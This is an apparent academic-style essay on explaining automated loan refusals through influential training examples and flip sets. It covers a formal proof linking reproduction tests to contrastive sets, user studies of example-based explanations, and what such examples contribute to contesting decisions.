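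But the question depends only on the lender having refused the loan, which the refusal letter proves. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) likewise take the prediction as given and look for changes to the input features that would alter it.

A better argument is that a lender who has to justify a refusal should say what the decision was based on, not only what would have changed it. "Without B we would have approved you" doesn't explain why B and the rest of the file together led to a refusal. Sun and colleagues' controller shows the basis for each decision because it computes the decision from the examples it displays. Whether a reproduction test would explain the refusal depends on how demanding the test is.

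### Why contrast might not need it

Lipton's condition requires a difference between the fact and the foil, not the whole cause of the fact. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a program that labels pictures of arthropods. The number of legs can explain why the program chose "spider" rather than "beetle", with no mention of eyes, wings or stingers, whereas a complete explanation of "spider" would have to cite all the causes. Requiring the complete explanation first removes the main advantage of asking a contrastive question.

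A contrast can also be accurate without a reproduction test. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) notes that a counterfactual that works on the actual model matches that model's behaviour by construction, because no approximation is involved. The same is true of a flip set that the lender has confirmed by retraining. The paper warns that a counterfactual can match the model's behaviour and still not be faithful, because it may be inconsistent with what the model learned about the data. A flip set found by a worst-case search could likewise be unrepresentative, and showing that the supporting examples yield the decision would not reveal this.

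### Weak and strong reproduction

A set of examples passes the weak test if training on it alone yields the decision. It passes the strong test if training still yields the decision no matter which other examples the lender adds from the file. The additions have to come from the file because otherwise someone could always invent a borrower who outweighs the rest.

In the five-borrower example, the contributions to refusal are +0.9 for A, +0.6 for B, +0.3 for C, −0.8 for D and −0.5 for E. D and E are always the worst additions.

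| Set | Sum alone | Lowest sum after additions | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | +0.3 | −1.0 | pass | fail |
| A | +0.9 | −0.4 | pass | fail |
| A and C | +1.2 | −0.1 | pass | fail |
| A and B | +1.5 | +0.2 | pass | pass |
| B and D | −0.2 | −0.7 | fail | fail |

C passes the weak test, although deleting C from the full file does not change the decision. The smallest set that passes the strong test is A and B. The strong test also deals with the single-label problem. Any group of defaulters passes the weak test, but it passes the strong test only if the decision stays the same when the lender adds the good payers.

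*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) draws a similar distinction for input features, calling a set of features "super sufficient" if it preserves the output both alone and with any other features added.

### A proof that links strong reproduction to flip sets

Let $N$ be the full file and $f(T)$ the decision about the applicant after training on a part $T$ of that file. Assume that training is deterministic, so each $T$ gives exactly one decision. The actual decision is $d=f(N)$, and $R$ is a flip set if $f(N\setminus R)\neq d$. Then **a set $S$ passes the strong test exactly when it shares at least one member with every flip set.**

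1. Suppose $S$ passes the strong test and some flip set $R$ shares no member with it. Deleting $R$ leaves all of $S$ in the file, so the decision must still be $d$. But $R$ is a flip set, so the decision must change, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose $S$ fails the strong test. Then some part $T$ of the file contains all of $S$ and yields a different decision. The examples outside $T$ form a flip set, and none of them is in $S$.

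The proof doesn't require contributions to be additive. In the lender's file, A and B are each a flip set on their own, so a set that passes the strong test must contain both. Every other flip set also contains A or B, because the sum can't fall below +0.2 while both stay in the file, so A and B together are enough to pass the test.

Ignatiev and colleagues proved the matching result for input features, building on Raymond Reiter's work on fault diagnosis in the 1980s. Their result covers training examples too if one treats each borrower's presence in the file as a yes-or-no feature. It also runs in the other direction, so the minimal flip sets are the minimal sets that share a member with every set that passes the strong test. ("Minimal" means that no member is superfluous.)

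*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) applies the result to simple machines that accept or reject words. One machine rejects "accc". The minimal changes that can get the word accepted are changing the first letter, as in "bccc", or changing both the second and fourth, as in "abcd". Guaranteeing a rejection therefore requires keeping the first letter and either the second or the fourth.

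As a consequence, an element belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive set. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives this result for features. In the lender's file, A and B belong to both kinds of set, and C, D and E belong to neither. So the questions of what guaranteed the refusal and what would have reversed it are about the same borrowers.

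The proof assumes that training is deterministic, but retraining on identical data can produce a different model, as *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) points out. The proof still works if the lender fixes the random seed, or if $f(T)$ is defined as the decision that most training runs on $T$ give.

Ignatiev and colleagues also note that their result applies to "why not a different decision?", not to questions about a particular foil. Suppose the lender can offer a smaller loan, and the applicant asks why she didn't get the full one. The relevant flip sets are then those whose removal leads to the full loan. By the same proof, a set shares a member with every one of these exactly when it rules out the full loan whatever examples the lender adds. It doesn't have to settle whether she gets a smaller loan or nothing. So even under the strong test, her contrast corresponds to ruling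 out the full loan, which can take fewer examples than reproducing the refusal.

### How large are these sets?

The two kinds of set are linked, but one can be harder to read than the other. The table shows the smallest set of each kind in each of four hypothetical files. The two voting examples use the five nearest borrowers, or all the borrowers if the file has fewer than five.

| File | Passes the weak test | Passes the strong test | Flip set |
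|---|---|---|---|
| Five borrowers whose contributions add up | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Vote with 3 defaulters closer than the third-nearest good payer | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Vote with 40 defaulters closer than the third-nearest good payer | 1 | 3 | 38 |
| 10,000 borrowers at +1 and 9,000 at −1 | 1 | 9,001 | 1,000 |

In the vote with 40 nearby defaulters, the smallest flip set is too long for the applicant to read, but she can read three examples, and any three of the 40 guarantee the refusal. Three defaulters from elsewhere in the file would pass only the weak test, because good payers closer to her could outvote them. The lender would still have to explain why it chose a particular three of the 40, since there are 9,880 possible trios.

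In the last file, however, no list of borrowers short enough to read could guarantee the refusal, because the supporting examples on it would have to outweigh all 9,000 opposing ones. Models that learn parameters from the whole file probably behave more like this file, since nearly every borrower has a little influence. For these models, requiring an explanation to pass the strong test before adding any contrast would rule out almost every explanation short enough to read. The weak test would rule out very little, since a single defaulter is often enough to pass it.

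Sufficient sets of input features tend to be larger than contrastive ones. On six datasets, Ignatiev and colleagues found that the average contrastive explanation had between 1.4 and 3.6 features, while the average sufficient set had as many as 7.5. They suggest that users may prefer contrastive explanations because they are shorter. The vote with 40 nearby defaulters shows that contrastive explanations needn't be shorter when they are made of training examples, which are often redundant.

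### What does it cost to check them?

If training is deterministic, one retraining is enough to confirm a flip set. To confirm by brute force that ten borrowers out of 20,000 pass the strong test, the lender would have to retrain with every combination of the other 19,990, and the number of combinations has more than 6,000 digits.

However, disproving a claim of strong reproduction can take little work. If the lender says that A and C guaranteed the refusal, someone can delete B, retrain the model, and get an approval with A and C still in the file.

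Theoretical work on input features shows a similar difference in cost. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, summarize earlier proofs about finding the smallest set of each kind:

| Model | Smallest contrastive set | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Neural network | NP-hard | $\Sigma_2^P$-hard |

A polynomial-time method is one whose work grows manageably with the size of the problem. Computer scientists think that NP-hard problems have no such method in general, and that $\Sigma_2^P$-hard problems are harder still. Here, a sufficient set must preserve the decision whatever values the other features take, as in the strong test. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that for neural networks the problem drops to NP-complete if the other features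 take fixed baseline values, which is closer to the weak test.

The five-borrower example is easy because its contributions add up. The lender can take the supporting borrowers in order, largest contribution first, until they outweigh all the opposing ones. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) describe a similar shortcut for neural networks that add up a separate term for each feature. They prove that allowing even small groups of features to interact makes the problem $\Sigma_2^P$-hard again. Training examples interact too, so the shortcut won't work for most models.

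*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that computing contrastive examples and then finding the smallest set that shares a member with each of them is often more efficient than searching for a sufficient set directly. A lender could begin by retraining without each borrower in turn. Any borrower whose removal alone reverses the refusal must belong to every set that passes the strong test. In the five-borrower file, these borrowers are A and B. In a large file there may be no such borrower, and the lender would have to test groups.

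A lender could also guarantee something more limited, such as that removing any ten or fewer borrowers from the training data would not change the refusal. Researchers study guarantees like this because an attacker might have planted false records in the data. For nearest-neighbour voting, *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) either establishes that no removal up to a chosen size changes a decision or returns a set whose removal does, which is a flip set. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019) shows how to prove such guarantees for decision trees without training on every possible dataset, of which there were about $10^{432}$ in one example.

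*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) gives a more general method that works for any deterministic training procedure, but it needs many more models as the number of removals grows. With 20,000 borrowers, it would take about 20,000 models to show that removing any one borrower wouldn't change the decision, and about 200 million to show the same for any pair. The applicant could learn from such a guarantee how firmly the file supports her refusal, but it wouldn't identify any borrower.

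### Contrasts drawn inside a selection or a stand-in model

The order does matter when the lender draws the contrast inside a smaller model. For example, a model built from B and D alone approves the applicant, so it contains no refusal to explain. Asking why a model refused the applicant makes sense only if it did so, and the lender should therefore check first that the smaller model reaches the same decision as the original.

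Reproducing the decision isn't enough, though. A model built from B, C and D has a sum of +0.1, so it refuses her, as the real model does. Without C, its sum is −0.2 and it approves her. In the full file, however, the refusal stands without C, at +0.2, so the lender would be wrong to conclude from the smaller model that C's record made the difference. But "without B we would have approved you" is true of the full file, whichever borrowers the lender shows alongside B.

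The same applies to stand-in models. *Reason to explain* (2023) presents REASONX, a tool that finds contrastive rules in a decision tree. When the tree stands in for another model, the tool's developers assume that the tree reproduces that model's decisions well. They need this assumption because a rule about what would change the tree's decision may not hold for the original model.

A simple model fitted to imitate a more complex one can match it well on average but poorly near the decision being explained. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a neural network on artificial data and chose 50 points where it was almost undecided between two classes. Burger then fitted a simple model to the network's output around each point. Over the whole neighbourhood, the average squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.054. Close to the chosen points it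 was 0.109, or a typical gap of about 33 percentage points.

The experiment altered inputs rather than training data, and all 50 points were borderline. But small changes can reverse borderline decisions, so people are likely to ask for a contrast there. The lender should therefore check that a stand-in gives the applicant the same decision as the real model both before and after the change described in the contrast. If the contrast is that removing B would lead to approval, this means retraining the real model without B, after which the stand-in is no longer needed to establish the contrast.

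### Necessity and sufficiency can give different rankings

Recent experiments on input features show how far the two criteria can diverge when researchers score one factor at a time. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked language models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families to match invented clients with financial advisers and to rate the risk of prompts. Each model named the three factors that had most influenced its answer. To measure necessity, the researchers changed each factor and recorded how often the answer changed. To measure sufficiency, they kept each factor, removed the other changeable information, and recorded how often the answer stayed the same.

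Depending on the model, the two rankings correlated at 0.18 to 0.35 for the advisers and 0.38 to 0.87 for the prompts. These results concern input features, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison on training examples. The results don't conflict with the proof, because keeping one factor and blanking the others is like the weak test.

Duplicate records could easily produce the same disagreement in training data. Suppose two identical defaulters add 2 to the refusal score, whether the lender keeps both or only one, and a third borrower adds 1. If the lender keeps one borrower at a time, the duplicates rank first, because each scores 2 and the third borrower scores 1. If it removes one borrower at a time, the third borrower ranks first, because removing that borrower lowers the score by 1, while removing one duplicate doesn't change it.

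In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that tests of this kind can rank the same two feature-based explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice of test must be justified by the explanation's purpose, using the example of the notices in which American lenders must give the "principal reasons" for a refusal. In the case of the duplicates, an applicant who wants to know which single record to challenge should see the third borrower first, because correcting one duplicate would leave the other in place. If she wants to know which record contributed most to the refusal, the lender should show her one of the duplicates and mention that there is another.

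## Do supporting and opposing examples help people understand and judge decisions?

An applicant who reads about borrowers B and D may better understand why she was refused, or she may only feel that she does. Researchers who test explanations on people measure whether they can predict what a model will do, whether they notice its errors, whether they make better decisions with its help, and whether they think its decisions are fair. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

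Few studies have tested whether supporting and opposing examples help people understand and judge decisions. Dodge (2022), in *Position*, cites a survey of 1,102 papers on explaining models by example, which found that fewer than five included adequate user testing. Most experiments also use examples that resemble the new case rather than examples that influenced the model. AIDE's study showed people both supporting and opposing examples, but it asked only for their opinions.

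### Predicting the model

If examples teach people how a model works, people who have seen them should be better at predicting its output. Dodge quotes a study by van der Waa and colleagues that compared rule-based explanations, example-based explanations and no explanation. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but examples had essentially no effect. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that both kinds of explanation give details about a single decision but not the reasoning behind it.

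Pairs of cases with different outcomes may teach more. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes an experiment in which Warren and colleagues taught people about blood alcohol levels, then asked them to predict new cases. Those who learned from counterfactuals were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for those given causal explanations and 59.0% for a control group. The gain is small, and the "model" was a standard formula. Still, a counterfactual works much like borrower D, the nearest borrower with the other outcome, because both show the learner where the answer changes.

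### Spotting errors

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 native English speakers to check a neural network's classifications of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Each participant saw 36 digits, half of which the network had misclassified. Each digit appeared beside three training examples of the number the network had assigned to it. One group saw the examples closest to the digit, as measured by the network's features, and the other saw those closest to a typical example of the assigned number.

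| | Closest examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of correct readings (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Average rating of misreadings (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Share of readings judged correctly | 65% | 70% |
| Seconds per digit | 15.7 | 12.9 |

Typical examples made people more suspicious of misreadings without making them doubt correct readings. This is probably because, when a network misreads a digit, the closest examples of the wrong number are unusual ones that happen to look like it, which makes the mistake seem reasonable. A lender could mislead people in the same way by showing them the defaulters who most resemble an applicant its model wrongly refused, which will make the refusal look sensible.

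The experiment had no group without examples, so it doesn't show whether three examples are better than none. No participants saw examples of other numbers, either. The typical examples would probably have been just as useful if the network hadn't been trained on them, because participants only needed to know what the number normally looks like. Examples can therefore help people spot errors without explaining the decision.

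Participants in both groups rated the examples as more helpful for correct readings (about 4.4 out of 5) than for misreadings (about 3.2), although the misreadings were where they needed help.

### Deciding with the model's help

Kenny and colleagues also describe a study by Chen and colleagues (2023), in which people without expertise classified census records and short biographies. Some had no help, while others saw a model's advice along with either the features that mattered most or similar examples. Examples were the only kind of explanation that improved overall accuracy on either task. On the census records, people who saw the important features did worse than people with no help.

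Overall accuracy can hide overreliance, which is following a model's advice when it is wrong. If a model is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their average accuracy, even if they catch fewer of its mistakes. Van der Waa and colleagues found that both rules and examples seemed to persuade people to follow incorrect advice, and that neither improved their performance over having no explanation.

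Examples can improve people's decisions for reasons other than their content. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts. Seeing two similar examples improved their decisions, and so did highlighting the words that mattered to the model. But highlighting random words also helped, perhaps because any highlighting makes people read more carefully. Tests of supporting examples on people therefore need the same control as reproduction tests: random examples with the same labels.

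*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports a loan-decision experiment in which 11 participants called examples an easy and fast way to compare applications, while 11 complained that the explanations lacked detail and were hard to trust fully. Counterfactual explanations generally lowered participants' understanding of what was on the screen, so contrast doesn't always make an explanation easier to follow.

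### Judging a decision fair

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, gave people fictional accounts of automated decisions that had gone against someone, such as a refused loan, a missed promotion or a frozen bank account. They compared four styles of explanation:

- **Input influence** lists how strongly each fact about the person counted for or against them.
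- **Sensitivity** describes which changes to those facts would have altered the decision.
- **Demographic** explanations give outcome statistics for groups of people.
- **Case-based** explanations describe a similar person. For a car insurance premium, this was Claire, a 38-year-old driver with a comparable record who had an accident the following year.

People who saw several explanation styles rated case-based explanations as less appropriate and the process behind them as less fair, most consistently when compared with sensitivity-based explanations. In the loan scenario, they also thought the outcome was less deserved. These differences mostly disappeared among people who saw only one style, whose ratings depended more on the scenario. Their situation was closer to that of a refused applicant, who normally gets one letter with one kind of explanation.

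In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) used a real model, a logistic regression that predicted reoffending from COMPAS data. More than 160 online workers judged its predictions, with explanations in the same four styles. The case-based explanation gave the number of people in the training data with the same features as the defendant and the share who had reoffended, such as 6 out of 10. Participants again judged this style the least fair. One objected that a defendant had been compared with only 22 people, of whom "only a little over 50%" had reoffended.

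That objection could mean that the explanation worked. If 6 identical people reoffended and 4 did not, the data support the prediction only weakly, and a reader should have doubts. The count is also a crude version of supporting and opposing examples, sorted by outcome rather than influence. A lender that wanted its refusals to seem fair would leave out the opposing examples. Binns and colleagues mention a related danger, that an explanation might exploit people's biases to inflate their sense of justice.

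A better measure is whether people give lower ratings to decisions that are less fair. Dodge and colleagues tested this by training one model on the raw data and another on data they had processed to reduce racial bias. They also included defendants whose prediction would have changed if their race had been different. They concluded that the best style of explanation for exposing unfairness may depend on whether it affects the whole model or particular cases.

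Whether people dislike comparisons depends on the setting. According to Kenny and colleagues, when Herlocker and colleagues tested 21 ways to explain a film recommendation, nearest-neighbour explanations did most to make people want to see the film. But a bad film recommendation does much less harm than being refused a loan because of a comparison with someone else who defaulted.

### Dodge's case against case-based explanation

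Dodge argues that designers should avoid case-based explanations unless the model is a nearest-neighbour vote or something similar. Dodge uses the term for explanations that show training examples similar to the new case. Dodge gives four reasons, which don't all apply equally to examples chosen for their influence.

The evidence that people dislike these explanations comes from Binns and colleagues, Dodge and colleagues, and van der Waa and colleagues. Van der Waa's result is the most serious because it concerns how people responded to wrong advice. Low fairness ratings are weaker evidence, since some of the predictions may have been unfair.

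Dodge also argues that two cases the same distance apart may get different decisions near the boundary between outcomes and the same decision far from it. The data also leave out relevant facts, so two drivers with similar files may differ in how much they drink or how willing they are to take risks. Examples chosen for their influence avoid the first problem, because influence doesn't depend on distance, but they don't avoid the second. An applicant who reads borrower B's file can still compare herself with B only on the facts the lender recorded.

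Dodge also objects that examples are weak evidence. A few similar people who reoffended don't prove that a defendant will, and arguing as if they did is the fallacy of proof by example. The examples may even contradict the decision. For 16% of the test cases in the 2019 study, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the predicted outcome. This is a strong objection to using examples to justify a decision, but someone who wants to challenge the decision would want to know that most people like her had the other outcome.

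To show people training examples, an organisation must still have its training data and be allowed to share them. Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy, since a combination of details such as gender, birth date and location can identify a person. These constraints apply equally to influential and similar examples.

Dodge suggests that explanations should focus more on the boundary between decisions, which case-based explanations essentially leave out. Flip sets don't have this weakness, because removing a flip set from the training data moves the boundary past the applicant.

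### Would faithful examples do better?

Su and colleagues reply that some studies found that people preferred other explanations (Binns and colleagues, Dodge and colleagues, and Wang and Yin, 2021), but that none of the case-based systems in those studies gave faithful explanations. In support of case-based explanations, they cite work that reports better understanding, better joint performance or more trust, including Cai and colleagues (2019) and Chen and colleagues.

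Nobody has tested this reply on the wrapper boxes that Su and colleagues built to give faithful explanations. They acknowledge they have not run a user study and recommend one.

The reply seems partly right about the 2019 experiment. Dodge and colleagues' model was a logistic regression, so its decisions were not majority votes among the identical people they counted. In a two-outcome vote among neighbours, most neighbours always have the outcome the model chose, so the contradictions in 16% of cases could not occur. But a vote can still be 3 to 2, and participants who objected to "a little over 50%" would probably object to that too.

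The reply explains the results of Binns and colleagues less well. Their scenarios were fictional, and they say they were not concerned with how faithfully an explanation conveyed a model's logic. Participants who read about Claire could not know whether her record had affected the premium. Faithfulness could therefore hardly have changed the ratings, unless a faithful system would have picked noticeably different people.

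Ford and Keane's results also suggest that a more faithful explanation isn't always more useful. The closest examples were chosen using the network's own features and weights, yet people found errors more easily with typical examples, which Ford and Keane chose by a separate procedure. A direct test of the reply would use one nearest-neighbour model and two groups of people. One group would see the five borrowers whose outcomes determined the model's decision, and the other would see five different borrowers with the same mix of outcomes. Experimenters would then compare how well each group predicted the model's decisions on new applicants. Asking people which explanation they preferred would not test the reply, because they couldn't tell which borrowers the model had used.

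Another reason for disappointing results may be that models measure similarity differently from people. Su and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2023), who showed that the images a network treats as neighbours may not look similar to people. Liu and colleagues also found that training a network to match human judgments of similarity could improve people's decisions. If the lender also used such a network to make its decisions, the examples could be both faithful and easy to compare.

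### Contrast and people's own skill

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested whether contrastive explanations help people learn to make decisions by themselves. They asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and inactive, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Participants answered 5 questions alone, 14 with or without AI suggestions, and then 5 more alone.

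A one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, the AI's suggestion for Natalie. A contrastive explanation compared pilates with resistance training, which many people would choose. According to this explanation, resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates would do more for her flexibility. Other groups either saw a comparison with a randomly chosen exercise or made their own choice first and then saw it compared with the AI's.

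| Help during the middle 14 questions | Correct during those questions | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a likely human choice | 56% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 57% | 43% |

The final scores account for how well people did at the start. People who saw a contrast with a likely human choice learned significantly more than people who saw one-sided explanations, who in turn did not learn significantly more than people who had no help. The likely choice seemed to work better than a random one, but that difference could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues measured skill straight after the session, so they don't know whether the gain lasts.

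Explanations that compared the AI's suggestion with an alternative did not make people better at resisting bad advice. In every group with AI suggestions, people followed between 53% and 60% of the wrong ones. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions got 14% right, compared with 29% for people who didn't. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that their study design contributed, because whenever the AI's suggestion was wrong, the explanation compared it with an even worse choice. A lender could produce the same effect by comparing a refusal only with a much larger loan than the applicant needed. The refusal would look sensible, but she would not find out why she couldn't have the loan she needed.

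How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned. This is a good reason not to rely on studies, including AIDE's, that only record whether people said an explanation helped. However, the explanations in this experiment compared features of exercises, and people might not learn as much from comparisons between past borrowers.

### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

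Miller proposed in 2023 that a decision aid should show the evidence for and against each option and leave the decision to the person, rather than recommend an answer. This approach is known as evaluative AI.

Buçinca and colleagues mention two encouraging tests of related ideas. In one, people used a language model to check factual claims. They were less likely to accept its wrong answers when they saw reasons a claim might be true alongside reasons it might be false. The other examined an interactive tool that lets people revise a hypothesis and see which evidence fits it. People generally dislike having an AI criticise a decision they have already made, but this tool seemed to avoid that problem.

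A lender could try the same approach with training examples, showing a loan officer A, B and C on one side and D and E on the other, with no suggested decision. But the fact-checkers saw evidence about the claim itself, whereas a supporting example is evidence about the model. An officer who sees B listed as a reason to refuse might assume that B defaulted, or be confused to learn that B repaid. Sorting the borrowers by outcome would be clearer, but the officer would no longer see which of them pushed the model towards refusal. The officer might also treat the three-to-two split as a recommendation.

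In the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities that need separate tests. An explanation may be readable and persuasive and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer, which can give people unjustified confidence in it. Sun studies highlighted words, written explanations and step-by-step reasoning, and includes an experiment on how evidence and explanations help people check a model's verdicts on factual claims.

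### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as substitute participants. Kenny and colleagues tried 14 models on adapted versions of five human studies and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had.

In the census task from Chen and colleagues, the most relevant one here, people did best with similar examples, next best with no help and worst with highlighted features. Four of the 14 models reproduced this order exactly. Nine had a rank correlation of 0.5, meaning they swapped two neighbouring places, and the remaining model scored 0.87. This is better than chance, but a test with only three conditions isn't very demanding, since half of all possible orders would score at least 0.5. On the biographies, the models were so accurate without help that explanations could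 improve their answers only slightly. Kenny and colleagues recommend using these simulations to supplement studies with people, not to replace them.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a more basic problem when they gave language models explanations of a text classifier and asked them to predict its output for new texts. The classifier classified half of the test texts correctly and half incorrectly, so a language model that ignored it and always gave the true answer would score 50%. Yet language models given only a task description and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets. On those datasets, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors without seeing any examples of its behaviour, presumably because the same texts were hard for both. Adding explanations then helped little, except on harder tasks such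 as telling anger from annoyance.

One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the language model has to learn from the explanations what each label means. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a different shortcut. They made up an explanation that gave only the real name of the predicted class, and it beat every other concept-based explanation they tried, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. They did not test training examples, but those would probably have the same advantage, because a few surgeons' biographies marked "Class 1" would show that "Class 1" means surgeon, whether or not those biographies influenced the classifier.

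## What can such examples contribute to accountability?

An applicant may understand perfectly well why a lender refused her and still think that the refusal was wrong. The information she needs then depends on what she is trying to do. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate three aims that people have in mind when they demand explanations:

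- Justification means showing that there are good grounds for using the model in the first place.
- Contestability means giving someone a basis for demanding that the lender revoke a past decision.
- Recourse means helping someone get a different decision in future.

Applicants who seek recourse accept the refusal and want to know what to change, whereas those who contest it think the lender made a mistake. The lender may prefer that they don't find the mistake.

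### Which examples serve which aim?

Supporting examples do little to justify a model. Huang and Grote point out that people judge a model's reliability by its track record over many cases, and that this is a job for experts rather than applicants. A list of ten past borrowers shows where the model picked up a pattern, but the pattern may still be wrong or unfair. Lists from many refusals would be more useful, because a doubtful record that appears on hundreds of them is worth investigating even if the lender would have refused all those applicants without it.

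A lender may also use such examples to justify a single refusal. It should then show the opposing examples too, or a close decision will look clear-cut.

None of these examples is much use for recourse. The applicant can't change whether borrower A defaulted. A flip set describes what would have happened with a different training file, but the lender will assess her next application with a model trained on the actual file. Comparing her record with that of D, the nearest borrower who repaid, might suggest something to change, but it doesn't show which difference mattered or whether she could copy it. Counterfactual explanations, such as "with two fewer missed payments you would have got the loan", suit this aim better. However, they can still involve impossible changes, such as being three years younger, or leave out the effect of one change on another, such as that of higher income on savings.

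Training examples are most useful to someone who wants to contest a decision, such as a refused loan. Supporting examples show her which records are worth checking for errors. Opposing examples may include similar borrowers who repaid, which gives her evidence from the lender's own files. A flip set shows that the decision depended on particular records, so an error in them could have caused the refusal. In 2019, Mittelstadt and colleagues called for more work on interactive explanations that make decisions easier to contest.

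### A wrong record behind the refusal

Suppose the applicant learns that A, who contributed +0.9 to a total of +0.5 for refusal, is recorded as having defaulted on a loan. She knows A, who insists on having repaid it.

She first has to show that the record is wrong. The evidence is in A's bank statements and the lender's ledger, and she has no right to see either. European data protection law lets people have false data about themselves corrected, but that right belongs to A. Without A's help, she can only ask the lender to check the record.

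She also has to establish that the error affected her. To test this, the lender should correct A's record and retrain the model rather than delete A, because testing only deletion could lead it to dismiss a valid complaint. For example, suppose that C's recorded default is false and that the model had given C a 0.5 probability of defaulting. Deleting C lowers the total from +0.5 to +0.2, so the refusal stands. In a logistic regression, correcting C's label moves the model about twice as far as deleting C, so the total falls by about 0.6, to −0.1, and the lender approves the loan.

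For a neural network, the lender should retrain with several random seeds, both with the correction and without it.

Some errors may go unreported because the applicant has reason to look for mistakes only among the borrowers who counted against her. Suppose that A, who counted against her, really repaid, that D, who helped her, really defaulted, and that each correction has twice the effect of deletion. Correcting A alone gives 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3, which is an approval. Correcting both gives 0.5 − 1.8 + 1.6 = +0.3, which is a refusal. The lender should therefore check the leading examples on both sides and correct every error it finds before retraining. Otherwise any applicant with enough patience could probably find some set of genuine errors whose correction gets her the loan.

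Huang and Grote distinguish evidence sufficient to trigger a review from evidence sufficient to overturn a decision, and use the lower standard in their definition. A credible doubt about A's record, together with a sign that A influenced her refusal, should be enough for her to get a review. To overturn the refusal, someone needs to retrain the model on corrected data and get an approval. Only the lender can do that, so it seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the lender at that point. If the lender says the error made no difference, it should have to show the retrained model's result.

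### Two accounts of contestability

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, where "revoked" also covers a review, a correction or a rerun. They have in mind a layperson, possibly with expert help, who faces a fully automated decision from an institution whose interests conflict with hers. The information doesn't have to explain how the model works. A measure of the model's uncertainty about her would count if it helped her case.

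In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) define contesting as finding evidence to challenge and possibly overturn a decision that may be incorrect. They judge correctness by the decision-maker's own standards. For example, a lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but accepts some mistakes by setting a threshold, such as an 80% chance of repayment. A refusal is normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid, and epistemically incorrect if her true chance of repaying, given the facts the lender uses, is above the threshold. If an applicant with a 75% chance would have repaid, refusing her is normatively incorrect even though the lender applied its rule correctly.

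They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse a decision:

- Predictive multiplicity, which means that other models, equally well supported by the data, disagree about the applicant.
- Incorrect feature values, such as a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name.
- Overruling evidence, meaning facts that the model never considered. For example, a student accused of cheating might produce handwritten drafts.

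To illustrate predictive multiplicity, suppose the lender could equally well have used any of 100 models that differ only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Seventy refuse the applicant and 30 approve her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a model drawn at random from such a collection has at least a 30% chance of misjudging her, because 30 models are wrong if she should be refused and 70 are wrong if she should be approved. This chance describes the lender's procedure. It doesn't mean that her own refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, since all 70 models that refuse her are right if refusal is right. She can still object that the decision on her loan depended partly on a random number.

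A lender that retrains its model with several random seeds to check its supporting examples already has these alternative models, and would only have to count how many of them reject the applicant's request.

Examples could also help her find overruling evidence. If she reads that A missed payments and then defaulted, she might point out that she missed her own payments during a hospital stay that the lender never recorded. She would then have to persuade a person that this matters, because none of the lender's models includes it.

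The list does not include mislabelled training cases. The argument about incorrect feature values concerns facts about the applicant and assumes that the model is correct. She disputes that assumption when she says that the lender trained the model on a false record. The corrected model is not one of the 100 alternatives either, because those must all come from the same data. But Freiesleben and colleagues also rely on a broader principle, that a conclusion drawn from defective information is unwarranted even if the reasoning is flawless. A false default in the training file is defective information, so their approach seems to allow a fourth kind of evidence, at least where correcting the file changes the decision about her.

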